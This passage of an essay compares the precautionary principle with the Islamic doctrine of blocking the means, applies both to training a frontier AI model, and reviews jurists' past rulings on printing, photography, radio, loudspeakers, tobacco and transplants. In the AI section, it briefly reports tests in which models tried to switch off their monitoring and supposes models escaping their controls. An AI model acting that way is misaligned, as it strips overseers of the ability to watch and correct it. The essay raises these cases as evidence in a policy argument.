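A strong version of the precautionary principle came out of a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text. The 32 participants, who included scientists, lawyers and activists, called for precautions against any threat to human health or the environment, without Rio's limit to serious or irreversible damage. They put the burden of proof on "the proponent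 of an activity, rather than the public" and wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action.

How demanding this requirement is depends on what the proponent must prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents should prove safety up to some threshold, and the view that they must prove it with absolute certainty is a misconception. Some versions are stricter. Sunstein quotes a European conference on the seas, which held that "even a small amount of doubt" should stop an activity if its worst case is serious enough.

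### Comparing the parts

Most versions of the precautionary principle combine a harm, a level of knowledge and a response. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's formulation, if a threat meets the harm condition under a given knowledge condition, people should take the recommended precaution. The table also covers the burden of proof and the treatment of benefits.

| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | Blocking the means |
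|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat to health or the environment | Anything revelation forbids and, for many jurists, other harms too |
| Knowledge | Less than full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established | Certainty or preponderant belief; for Malikis and Hanbalis, frequent abuse can be enough |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On whoever wants to go ahead | Usually on whoever wants to forbid |
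| Response | Cost-effective prevention | Precautionary measures, after a look at the alternatives | Forbidding the act |
| Benefits | Count through cost-effectiveness | Not stated | For some jurists, a weightier benefit lifts the ban |

The two rules usually address different kinds of uncertainty. Jurists never required certainty before blocking a means, so they would have found little new in Principle 15. But they usually knew how an act could cause harm and were unsure only whether it would. Someone who digs a well in a dark road, for example, knows that people could fall in but not whether anyone will. Regulators worry about cases like a new chemical, where scientists may not know whether it hurts anyone at all.

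In decision theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms, people face "risk" when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, "uncertainty" when they know the outcomes but have little or no idea of the probabilities, and "ignorance" when they do not know all the outcomes. Al-Shatibi's grades describe how often an act leads to harm, so a jurist needs at least a rough idea of the probability to use them. Supporters of the precautionary principle are mainly concerned with uncertainty and ignorance.

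Malik's ban on certain credit sales is a partial exception, because he could not know how many of them hid a loan, though he knew that many did and how the trick worked. A closer classical parallel to the precautionary principle is the Mejelle's distinction between a mere fancy and a possibility with evidence behind it. The philosopher David Resnik similarly requires a threat to be plausible, which a good scientific argument can show even when nobody can say how probable the threat is. But the Mejelle does not use its distinction to forbid anything.

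Another difference is that blocking the means mostly concerns harm that results from other people's choices, as when someone answers one insult with another, while the precautionary principle mostly concerns the physical effects of substances and machines. A jurist who blocks a means therefore needs to know how people behave. AI raises both concerns, since criminals may misuse a model and the model may do damage that nobody intended.

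Blocking the means presumes that an act is permissible, which puts the burden of proof on those who would prohibit it, and Wingspread reverses that burden. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to study it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong version partly because it requires firms to research the risks. A mufti who waited for critics to bring evidence against an AI model would have the same problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

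The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed sharing the burden of proof. Opponents of an activity would offer some evidence of possible serious harm, and proponents would supply information about the activity before anyone approved it. This would suit Islamic law better than Wingspread's reversal, because a jurist could keep the presumption of permissibility and still require the developer to disclose what it knows.

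Blocking the means covers religious and moral harms that neither the Rio nor the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle mentions. If a chatbot led many of its users to stop praying, a jurist might block it even if it damaged nobody's health. Blocking the means covers environmental damage less directly. *Application of Sadd al-Dhara’i’ Theory in Curbing the Climate Change* (Wan Hassan and Md Noor, 2025) argues that protecting the environment is part of protecting life and property. This argument applies clearly to a poisoned river, but less clearly to the loss of a remote species that nobody uses.

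The precautionary principle allows a wider range of responses than blocking the means. Sunstein reports that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions. In the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. In the others, regulators add a margin of safety, require the best available technology, or prohibit the activity unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. Only prohibition resembles blocking the means, though jurists can also call an act disliked instead of forbidden. Sunstein himself would match the response to the evidence, which might justify only more research if it is weak, public disclosure if it is stronger, and controls if it is stronger still.

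The two rules are more alike in how they treat benefits. Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim allow an otherwise banned means when its benefit outweighs the harm. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines likewise require proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits. The Commission also gives health priority over economic considerations, much as jurists rank life above wealth. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. The same objection applies to a jurist who ranks interests by category and ignores their size.

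### Do the existing comparisons show equivalence?

Most work that connects the precautionary principle with Islamic law is about the environment or genetic modification. An exception is Ijaiya (2018), an article in *Sustainable Development* on Islamic banking in Nigeria, which gives the clearest statement that the precautionary principle and blocking the means are equivalent. Ijaiya writes that the precautionary principle in Islamic law derives from blocking the means, and cites the verse on *ra'ina* and the Prophet's ban on gifts from debtors to their creditors. But in both cases people could see how the harm would come about, so neither involves scientific uncertainty.

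Ijaiya's modern example is a lawsuit to stop construction of a Standard Chartered building in Lagos because the bank had not complied with the law on environmental assessments. A court could decide whether the bank broke that law without using either doctrine.

Wan Hassan and Md Noor call blocking the means "this precautionary principle" but do not compare the two. They apply it to logging, open burning and pollution in Malaysia. In one of their cases, toxic waste in the Kim Kim river in 2019 led more than 4,000 people to seek medical treatment. People already knew that dumping toxic waste was harmful, and Malaysian law prohibited it. The case is a good argument for enforcing the law, but it does not show what a jurist should do about a substance whose effects nobody understands.

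Hasim, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Prinsip Berjaga-jaga (Precautionary Principle) dalam Melindungi Alam Sekitar Akibat Bioteknologi Moden*, come closer to the modern precautionary principle. They held focus groups in Malaysia with 26 experts on biotechnology, policy, industry and religion to discuss a guideline that allows precautions against unlikely harms if evidence or a reasonable hypothesis supports them. The experts approved the guideline and extended it to human health and biodiversity. But several of them represented Buddhist, Hindu or Christian groups, and while their agreement shows that the guideline is acceptable in Malaysia, it doesn't show that classical jurists taught it.

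Hasim and colleagues claim in their own discussion that Rio's approach is deeply embedded in Islamic teaching. They mention the treaty of Hudaybiyya, when the Prophet postponed a pilgrimage for a year to avoid war with the Meccans, and the trench that Muslims dug to protect Medina. These were sensible precautions, but against a known enemy. Their Malay version of Principle 15 also drops the condition that measures must be cost-effective. It states instead that uncertainty is no reason to reduce the cost of effective prevention.

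They also cite an Indonesian study of international trade in living modified organisms, which are organisms altered with modern biotechnology. The study justifies the precautionary principle by appealing to both blocking the means and unrestricted public interest. This is a reasonable case for adopting the principle, but if the principle's support comes from two doctrines with different conditions, it is probably not equivalent to either.

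*The Islamic perspective of applicability of the precautionary principle in international trade* (Ansari and Zainudin, 2013) relies on another idea, that food must be wholesome (*tayyib*) as well as permissible. This requirement may fit the strong version of the precautionary principle better than blocking the means does, because a producer might have to show that the food is wholesome. However, it would not extend easily from food to software.

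Iranian scholars have also taken up the precautionary principle. Asadi and Khorsandiyan (2022), in *A Comparative Study of the Principle of Precaution in Modern Law*, describe it as extending the duty of prevention beyond inevitable dangers. *A Comparative Analysis of the Precautionary Principle in Civil Liability* bases it on the no-harm maxim and the rules on causing harm indirectly (*tasbib*), and does not mention blocking the means. It reports that French judges now sometimes treat a failure to anticipate or assess a risk as a fault in itself, and says that Iranian law could move in the same direction. This paper is the most careful of the comparisons because it argues for developing Islamic law instead of claiming that Islamic law always contained the principle.

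Some philosophers distinguish prevention, which deals with harms that are sufficiently probable, from precaution, which extends to harms whose probability or extent nobody can estimate. Nearly all the Islamic examples in these works are cases of prevention. The works make it plausible that a Muslim state could adopt the precautionary principle without departing from Islamic law, but none shows that the principle is the same as blocking the means. Ijaiya, like Wan Hassan and Md Noor, assumes that it is.

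### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and calls it a truism. He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulating any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version gives no guidance because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so it forbids both.

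For example, strict testing of new medicines protects some patients from dangerous drugs but keeps others from drugs that would have helped them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A tighter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. If the expense had driven people from public supplies to private wells, some would have drunk more arsenic. Sunstein thinks people miss such effects partly because they notice the losses a new technology might bring more than the benefits they would forgo without it.

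One reply is that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel adds a requirement of proportionality. A version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends, and regulators should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Suppose a rule against any possible disaster led a government to ban nuclear power, but burning more coal instead might also cause a disaster. The rule would then forbid the ban too, and the government would have to require stronger evidence or choose a different safety target.

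The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Sven Ove Hansson's example of maximin, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

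| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best that people could have achieved in the same situation. Adding iron falls short of that best result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so minimax regret favours adding iron. Each rule has defenders who consider it precautionary.

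Maximin can also be absurdly cautious. It prefers an option that yields 7 or 6 to one that yields 15 or 5, even if the better result is 99% likely. Gardiner therefore uses it only under four conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
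3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Sunstein has since moved some way towards this view. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. In *Averting Catastrophe*, he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

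### Can jurists avoid the same problem?

Ibn Abd al-Salam's rule for weighing harm against benefit avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes, because it never forbids both acting and not acting. Under this rule, the lives a new medicine would save count as much as the lives it would endanger. Similarly, a jurist who chooses the lesser of two evils permits at least one option.

The short maxim that averting harm comes before securing benefit is harder to defend. If losing a useful medicine is itself a harm, then approving a risky drug and refusing it both cause harm, and the maxim, taken literally, rules out both. Jurists can avoid this only by comparing the two harms, as Ibn Abd al-Salam did.

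Blocking the means has a similar weakness. Jurists block the means to harm and open the means to benefit, but the same act can be both. A jurist who looks only at the harm makes the mistake Sunstein describes. Supporters of the Saudi ban on women driving made this mistake when they overlooked that families would hire foreign drivers.

Weighing harms against benefits also requires some idea of how much each should count. In the lake case, a jurist might follow AbuTaleb and colleagues, who rank definite harms above speculative benefits. The iron will certainly harm the animals and may not save the lake, so the jurist would not add it, which is also the maximin choice. But with frontier AI, the largest benefits and the largest harms are both speculative, so this ranking does not help.

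Ibn Abd al-Salam's advice to hold back until the benefits and harms are clear is consistent, since it forbids acting but not waiting. But he treats waiting as safe, and Sunstein's examples show that waiting can also lead to deaths. The jurists' rules can therefore avoid contradiction, but people applying them still need to ask what harm a delay would do.

### Training a model before anyone can show it is safe

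Suppose an AI company wants to train a model more capable than any that exists. Neither its engineers nor its critics can show whether people would be able to control the model, and nobody can give a reliable probability of catastrophe. If all goes well, the model might speed up medical research. No known fatwa addresses such a decision, so the two Islamic verdicts in the table apply classical rules to a case that classical jurists never considered. The Rio and Wingspread verdicts also apply those texts beyond their subjects, which are environmental policy and public health.

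| Rule | May the company train the model? |
|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Yes, but uncertainty does not excuse putting off cost-effective safeguards |
| Wingspread statement | No, until the company can show that training is safe enough |
| Gardiner's maximin | No, if all four conditions hold |
| Blocking the means | Yes, unless critics show that such training usually leads to harm or, for Malikis and Hanbalis, often does |
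| Ibn Abd al-Salam's advice on hidden harms | Not yet |

The Wingspread statement and blocking the means differ most clearly on the new model, because nobody has shown its training to be either safe or dangerous. Under Wingspread, the company must wait until someone shows that the training is safe, whereas blocking the means lets it go ahead until someone shows that the training is dangerous. Ibn Abd al-Salam's advice is closer to strong precaution, so a jurist who wanted an Islamic basis for the Wingspread verdict would do better to start with that advice than with blocking the means.

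The case clearly meets two of Gardiner's conditions, since experts' estimates of the risk range from under 1% to 25%, and an outcome such as human extinction would be unacceptable. The other two are debatable. Dying patients will care a great deal about getting new medicines a few years earlier, though healthy people may care little. Whether the threat is realistic depends partly on how much weight one gives to tests in which existing models tried to switch off their monitoring.

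Maximin also gives the company no reason to stop if a rival would train an equally dangerous model anyway, because the worst case is the same whether or not it stops. A restriction that bound every developer would remove this difficulty.

New evidence could bring the verdicts closer. If tests showed that models of this kind usually escaped their controls during training and did serious damage, a jurist would have the link that blocking the means requires. Even without such evidence, the duty to investigate a possible harm could support requiring tests on smaller models and better containment first, which would come close to the Rio verdict through a different doctrine.

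Blocking the means can also be the stricter rule. Suppose the company wanted to train a small, easily controlled model whose only purpose was to run an online casino. There would be no scientific uncertainty about what it did and no danger of catastrophe, so the Rio Declaration would give no reason to stop. Wingspread would give one only if gambling counted as a threat to health. A jurist could still forbid the training because it leads to gambling, which the Quran prohibits.

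## Rulings on printing, photography, radio and loudspeakers

People who want jurists to accept AI often argue that jurists once resisted the printing press, the camera, the radio and the loudspeaker, that all four proved useful, and that jurists should not repeat the mistake. For example, You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* describes the conditions behind that alleged ban as "identical" to those behind resistance to transformative technologies today.

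This history is a precedent for caution about a dangerous technology only where the jurists objected because they feared harm. Such a fear is a prediction, and later events can show whether it was right. A jurist who thinks a hadith forbids a machine, or that using it spoils a prayer, would object even if it never hurt anybody.

### The printing press

Ayalon explains in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that nobody has found an archival copy of either of the two Ottoman edicts that supposedly banned printing in the languages of Islam on pain of death. The edicts are usually attributed to Sultan Bayezid II in 1485 and Sultan Selim I in 1515. The historian Wahid Gdoura traced the story to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who seems to have relied on rumour.

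In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traces the rumour that the sultans banned printing from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottomans, who adopted it, and then to twentieth-century historians. She argues that European scholars thought of the Ottomans as inadequate and wanted an explanation for why they did not print (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

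The sultans did not suppress printing as such. Jewish exiles from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the mid-1490s, and an Armenian press opened there in 1567. But a missing edict does not prove that the sultans welcomed printing, and Ayalon notes that historians still think they may have distrusted it.

The evidence for religious opposition is mixed. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) quotes an early European claim that the Turks thought their scriptures would cease to be scriptures if printed. Yet Muslims had been making block prints, including some of the Quran, since the tenth century. Ayalon cites one historian who concludes that some religious scholars opposed printing. Another historian Ayalon cites, Guy Burak, argues that the opponents included members of the official hierarchy, who were attached to a manuscript culture in which scholars decided which texts and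 copies were authoritative.

The Ottoman state licensed printing in Arabic script in 1727. Sultan Ahmed III issued a decree listing as many as ten benefits of printing, and Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Christianity, received permission to open a press. The empire's chief mufti, Yenişehirli Abdullah Efendi, supported him with a fatwa. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) reports that Müteferrika could not print books on Islamic law, hadith, theology or the interpretation of the Quran, that three judges were to check the accuracy of what he did print, and that the head of a Sufi lodge was to oversee the proofreading.

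The requirement to check books before publication was a precaution against harm, since a printer's mistake, unlike a copyist's, is repeated in every copy. The same fear may explain why the mufti excluded religious books, where an error could mislead people about their duties, though he may also have been protecting the scholars' control over religious teaching. Either way, he permitted printing, restricted its most sensitive use and appointed inspectors.

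Opinion then changed gradually, and religious scholars did much to change it. Two chief judges ran the press at intervals after Müteferrika's death. When the state founded a new press in 1797, mainly because it urgently needed textbooks, a professor from a religious college became its first director. The ban on religious books also lapsed, and Istanbul's presses were printing them by the early nineteenth century.

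Ottoman printers produced few books even after the licence. Ayalon counts 24 books, about 13,000 copies in all, printed in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800, whereas European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in the fifty years up to 1500. If the Ottomans printed so little with official permission, the lack of it cannot fully explain why they had printed nothing in their own languages before.

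### Photographs and recorded voices

The objection to photography came from hadiths about images. In *The Legal Status of Pictures and Photography*, Usmani, a Pakistani Hanafi jurist, collects fourteen of them. In one, God will order picture-makers on the Day of Resurrection to bring their creations to life. In another, the Prophet tears down a curtain with images on it and condemns people who imitate God's creation. Most classical jurists concluded that making pictures of people or animals is forbidden. Some Malikis forbade only images that cast a shadow, such as statues, and cited a hadith exempting a print on cloth.

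Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, Grand Mufti of Egypt from 1914 to 1920, argued that the hadiths do not cover photographs. He held that they forbid creating a likeness that did not exist before, which imitates God's creation, whereas a photographer only captures a shadow the subject has already cast. Salim Baghithan, a mufti of Tarim in Yemen, used the same argument, according to SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling on Photography in Islam?*.

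His critics thought he was excusing the photographer on a technicality. Mustafa al-Hamami compared him to a man who releases a lion into a crowd and then says the lion did the killing. Al-Albani argued that people work hard to build a camera, aim it and develop the film, so the picture is their work. Usmani adds that murder is murder whether the killer uses a knife or a gun.

Usmani's comparison with killing assumes that the method of making an image is irrelevant, which is what he needs to prove. The law forbids killing because of the result, so the weapon makes no difference. If it forbids image-making because the artist competes with God as a creator, the method might matter a great deal. Al-Muti'i's critics have a stronger argument from the wording of the hadiths, most of which condemn pictures without saying how people make them.

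The Syrian scholar al-Buti opposed any distinction between photographs and drawings, partly "out of precaution". The precaution was against disobeying God rather than against a danger from cameras, so it has little bearing on whether to release a machine that might injure people.

One argument in the debate did involve blocking the means. Some Muslims held that the Prophet forbade images only because the first believers had recently worshipped idols, so the prohibition ended once that danger had passed. Ibn Daqiq al-Id (d. 1302) replied that, according to the hadiths, images are forbidden because they imitate God's creation, and that this reason never expires. The twentieth-century Egyptian scholar Ahmad Shakir thought the danger had returned, because the state was putting up statues to honour famous people.

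Opinion on photography changed partly because states began to require photographs. Usmani still equates photographs with drawings but allows them for passports, visas and identity cards. He relies on older rulings that let Muslims trade with foreign coins showing a crowned king. He also hesitates to forbid television as image-making, because a live picture vanishes at once and is more like a shadow than a drawing. By that reasoning, a picture on a phone screen might be permissible as long as no one prints it.

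The phonograph, an early machine for recording and playing sound, met less resistance. *Written in Wax* (Witkam, 2018) dates the earliest known fatwa on it to 1899. In that fatwa, Sayyid Uthman, a scholar in Batavia (now Jakarta), permitted the phonograph provided people used it decently. He held that listening to a recorded Quran earns no religious reward, because no human mouth is reciting it. A mufti in Singapore thought the listener would be rewarded.

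Sayyid Uthman also wrote that a man may listen to a recording of an unrelated woman's voice unless it arouses lust, just as he may look at her shadow or reflection. This resembles blocking the means, because the harm lies in what the listening might lead to. But he forbade only the harmful use, not the machine itself.

### Radio in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's first dispute over electrical communication began before the country had a broadcasting station. In 1926 the Ikhwan, tribal fighters who had helped Ibn Saud conquer much of Arabia, denounced him for introducing the telegraph, the telephone and the car. He referred their complaints to the religious scholars.

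In a fatwa of 1927, the scholars suspended judgment on the telegraph because either permitting or forbidding it would require knowing what it was. They wrote that it was new, that they did not know its true nature and that they had found no discussion of it by earlier scholars.

They also supported the king's authority. Khashoggi (2014), in *How Did The Scholars Disappoint King Abdullah?*, credits them with a lasting rule that Muslims must obey the ruler on disputed questions unless he openly abandons Islam. Ibn Saud defeated the Ikhwan at Sabilla in 1929. The Press Association's *WIRELESS IN THE EAST* reports that by January 1931 he had ordered fifteen wireless stations from the Marconi company, and four sets mounted on lorries to keep him in touch with Mecca and Riyadh while he crossed the desert.

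The best-known story about the end of the resistance concerns radio. As Qadhi tells it in *When the Radio and TV were Introduced to the Saudi Society*, a recorded talk, scholars suspected that the voice from the radio came from sorcery. The king then had someone recite the Quran on air. The scholars reasoned that sorcery could not transmit the Quran and withdrew their objection.

The story may well be embellished, since Qadhi is passing on an oral tradition. It fits what is known of the first station. Saudipedia's *Saudi Radio* (2026) dates its opening to 1949, and Arab News' *Radio has its history and legacy in the Kingdom* (2013) reports that it broadcast recitations of the Quran. But by then officials had been using wireless for almost two decades, so the king had not waited for every scholar to be convinced.

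If the story is true, the scholars were applying a sound rule to a false belief. Islamic law forbids sorcery, and they thought they were hearing it. They learned nothing about radio waves from the recitation, but they trusted it as a test. It would not have reassured someone who feared what broadcasters might say. Qadhi adds that the arrival of television went much worse, and that militants stormed Riyadh's first station in 1966 to demand an end to broadcasts.

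### Loudspeakers in prayer

In South Asia, Hanafi jurists of the Deobandi movement argued over whether an imam could lead prayers through a loudspeaker. Worshippers follow the imam's voice, bowing and prostrating when he does. If the loudspeaker only makes his voice louder, they are still following him. But if it produces a new sound, they may be following something outside the prayer, and their prayer may not count.

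Newslaundry's *why do muslims recite the azan* (2017) credits Ashraf Ali Thanawi, a leading Deobandi scholar, with an influential argument for permitting loudspeakers. He held that a loudspeaker only carries the voice further without altering it, so it does not distract the congregation.

Muhammad Shafi, another Deobandi jurist, first ruled that following a loudspeaker invalidated a worshipper's prayer. He later held that mosques should avoid loudspeakers in prayer, but that a prayer performed with one was valid.

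Mian (2017), in *Troubling Technology*, examines the treatise in which Shafi set out his reasons for changing his ruling on loudspeakers. Mian argues that Shafi based the change on the Hanafi school's own way of reasoning from case to case, although the public benefit of loudspeakers and new scientific information about their sound both appear to explain it. On this reading, learning how the loudspeaker worked gave Shafi a reason to reconsider the question but did not determine his answer.

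These arguments were about whether a prayer counts, and had little to do with noise, the harm that loudspeakers went on to cause. *The Acoustics of Muslim Striving* (Khan, 2011) retells a scene from a novel set in Lahore after the partition of India in 1947. An old woman misses the call to prayer in her first house there. Her second house is beside a mosque, and the loudspeaker ruins her concentration when she prays. She calls it a satanic instrument, and the family eventually moves out.

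A jurist could treat what she complains about much like Samura's visits to his palm tree, as a lawful act that makes a neighbour's home unbearable. In India, the courts have taken up the problem instead. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000, in a case about a church, that no religion can claim loudspeakers as an essential part of its worship. This leaves the authorities free to restrict the volume and the hours.

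### Tobacco, where permission was the mistake

Tobacco reached the Ottoman Empire around 1600, about a thousand years after the Prophet, so no verse or hadith mentions it. Jurists disagreed about it from the start. Of two Maliki jurists in Cairo, Ibrahim al-Laqani forbade smoking and Ali al-Ajhuri allowed it. In 1682 Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, a Hanafi in Damascus, wrote a treatise defending it. Many others classed smoking as disliked, meaning that it is discouraged but not a sin.

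Tobacco's defenders relied on the presumption that things are permissible. They argued that tobacco does not make people drunk, and that if it made a particular person ill, only that person had to give it up. This was reasonable given what they knew, because lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking and nobody was keeping the records that would have revealed the connection.

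Some authorities did ban smoking. Sultan Murad IV made it a capital offence in 1633, but the ban did not last. The Wahhabis of Arabia forbade it long before there was good medical evidence of harm. The Arab Bureau's *File 756/1917 Pt 2-3 ‘ARAB BULLETIN Nos 66-114’*, a collection of British intelligence from the First World War and just after, contains a report that the Shi'is of Hasa, in eastern Arabia, could not smoke even in their own homes and faced severe punishment if they did. These early bans are poor evidence of foresight. Opponents complained of tobacco's smell, cost and novelty, and although some also thought it unhealthy, they could not have known how deadly it was.

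Studies in the 1950s showed that smoking causes lung cancer, and rulings slowly became stricter. In 2009 the Indonesian Ulema Council forbade smoking in public places and by children and pregnant women, but its members could not agree whether smoking was forbidden or only disliked for everyone else. A year later Muhammadiyah, which had classed smoking as permissible, declared it forbidden because it harms smokers and the people around them. Nahdlatul Ulama continued to call it disliked.

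On smoking, jurists did what critics of religious conservatism ask of them. They presumed that a new thing was allowed, waited for evidence and revised their rulings in response. But the revision came half a century after the evidence was strong, and smokers died in the meantime.

### Did jurists wrongly resist technology?

Sorting the objections by type shows how few of them were predictions of harm.

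| Technology | Objection | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Errors would spread in many copies | Harm |
| Photography | A picture imitates God's creation | Text |
| Phonograph | A woman's recorded voice may arouse lust | Blocking the means |
| Phonograph | A recorded Quran earns the listener no reward | Worship |
| Radio | The voice comes from sorcery | Text, applied to a false belief about the device |
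| Loudspeaker | The congregation may not be following the imam | Worship |
| Loudspeaker | The noise disturbs the neighbours | Harm |
| Tobacco | Smoking damages health | Harm |

This list gives little support to the argument from past resistance. Most of the objections based on harm were sound, since printers do multiply errors, loudspeakers do disturb people, and smoking kills. The objections that now seem most foolish were not about harm. Being wrong about whether God forbids photographs does not show that a jurist is bad at judging danger.

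It is also unclear whether the textual objections were wrong. The popularity of a technology can refute a prediction that it will ruin society, but not a reading of a hadith. Almost every Muslim now owns photographs, and al-Albani would answer that a practice can be common and still be sinful.

The Saudi ban on women driving is a better example for critics of religious caution, because its supporters did predict harm and were wrong. Their mistake is a good reason to demand evidence from a jurist who wants to restrict AI, but not to ignore him if he has evidence.

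The examples may also mislead because people remember failed bans better than successful ones. Suppose jurists warned against twenty new things and were right about fifteen. People would retell the five mistakes, such as a scholar's belief that the radio was bewitched, but rarely mention the fifteen sound warnings, which would soon look like common sense. Someone who knew only the stories would conclude that jurists are always wrong about new things. No count of such rulings is known, so the true proportion could be better or worse than in this example. For the same reason, tobacco alone cannot show that jurists should be stricter.

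Even a poor record on these technologies would not settle what to do about AI, because some mistakes are harder to correct than others. If the Deobandi jurists had been wrong to allow loudspeakers, mosques could have switched them off the next day. A king who regretted his wireless stations could have closed them. Not every effect could be undone, since nobody can recall every copy of a bad book, but people stayed in control of the machines and could restrict them once they saw the damage. The permanent loss of control that some people fear from AI would leave no such opportunity.

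Mistaken restrictions also do harm. If the Ottoman sultans really had kept printed books from their subjects for two centuries, learning would have suffered enormously, and lifting the ban later would not have undone the damage.

Fazal doubts the comparison with AI for a different reason. He argues that earlier machines mostly helped people communicate and calculate, whereas AI changes how they produce knowledge and whom they hold responsible. In the preamble to Resolution 258, its ruling on AI, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy recalls its earlier resolutions on moral rights, smart contracts, and praying behind a telephone, radio or television. These subjects would have given its members little practice in judging whether a machine is dangerous.

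### Learning the facts and revising rulings

The record is more useful as a guide to method. Jurists hold that a ruling requires a correct conception of its subject (*tasawwur sahih*), and Fazal explains that a mufti must therefore consult specialists outside the religious sciences. The Saudi scholars of 1927 followed this principle when they refused to rule on the telegraph because they did not understand it.

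When al-Muti'i published a treatise on the phonograph, one critic complained that he had not described the machine adequately. Witkam reports that al-Muti'i denied this, but in a pamphlet of 1906 or 1907 explained again how it worked. Both men evidently assumed that a jurist who could not describe a device should not rule on it.

Jurists who agreed on the facts could still disagree on the ruling. Al-Muti'i and al-Albani had no important disagreement about what happens inside a camera, but they disagreed about whether a photograph was an image in the sense of the hadith, which an engineer could not settle. Expert advice would probably settle more of the argument about AI safety, because much of that dispute is over what a system can do and whether its safeguards work. Jurists would still have to decide how much danger the law allows.

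The facts about AI also change much faster. A mufti who understood the phonograph in 1900 still understood it in 1910, but a ruling based on what a chatbot could do two years ago may already be wrong. A jurist could allow for this by naming the abilities and safeguards the ruling depends on and setting a date to review it.

Shafi's treatise is a good model for revising an opinion, because he published his reasons for abandoning his earlier one so that other jurists could check them. The fatwa for Müteferrika's press is a useful model for ruling while the facts are still uncertain. The chief mufti allowed printing to begin with dictionaries and other secular works, under inspection, and excluded the books in which he may have thought mistakes would matter most. A jurist could likewise allow an AI system in work where people can find and correct its errors, and prohibit more dangerous uses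 until there is evidence that it is safe. But this works only if the limited use is itself safe, which the jurist would need to establish before it began.

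## Rulings on organ transplants, cloning and genetic engineering

Modern councils of jurists, advised by doctors, have permitted some uses of medical techniques and held back others, much as the Ottoman mufti did when he let a printer begin with dictionaries. Their rulings on organ transplants, cloning and genetic engineering are more detailed than his, and are the obvious models for a ruling on AI.

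### The Academy's ruling on transplants

Surgeons who take an organ from a living donor injure one person to heal another. Article 25 of the Mejelle forbids removing an injury by a similar one, so under that article the ruling should depend on how badly the operation hurts the donor. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988), the council did not cite the article, but its rules on living donors fit it well:

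- A person may give blood or skin, because the body replaces them.
- Nobody may take the heart of a living person, who would die without it.
- Nobody may take both corneas of a living person, who would go blind.
- If disease forces surgeons to remove an eye, they may give its cornea to somebody else.

The council left open the case of a donor who would lose only part of an important function. This seems to include donating one of two kidneys, even though that is the most common organ donation by a living person.

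Surgeons may take an organ from a dead person if it will keep the recipient alive or restore a basic function such as sight. The dead person must have agreed, or the heirs must agree. Nobody may sell an organ, but the council did not decide whether a recipient may offer a gift in thanks. It deferred all other cases, then ruled on two of them in 1990, organs from fetuses and genital transplants.

The rule about dead donors depends on how death is defined. In 1986 the council had accepted brain death, the complete and irreversible loss of brain function, as death even if a machine keeps the heart beating. Albar (2012) reports in *Organ transplantation* that Saudi surgeons began using brain-dead donors immediately and had transplanted more than 3,600 of their organs by the end of 2008.

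*The Moral Status of Organ Donation and Transplantation Within Islamic Law* (Padela and Auda, 2020) reports that two other bodies disagreed, the Muslim World League's academy in Mecca and the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences in Kuwait. Both let doctors withdraw life support from a brain-dead patient, but held that legal death comes only when the heart and breathing stop. The main dispute was over whether medical science could create a new legal standard of death, and doctors could not settle that question for them.

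### Muhammad Shafi's prohibition

Muhammad Shafi, the Deobandi jurist who changed his ruling on loudspeakers, forbade organ donation in 1967. According to Maravia (2026) in *Beyond Mufti Shafis Fatwa*, Shafi argued that removing an organ mutilates a body that belongs to God and delays the burial. He also feared that donation would lead to trafficking, as in the Calcutta bone trade, in which dealers sold human skeletons.

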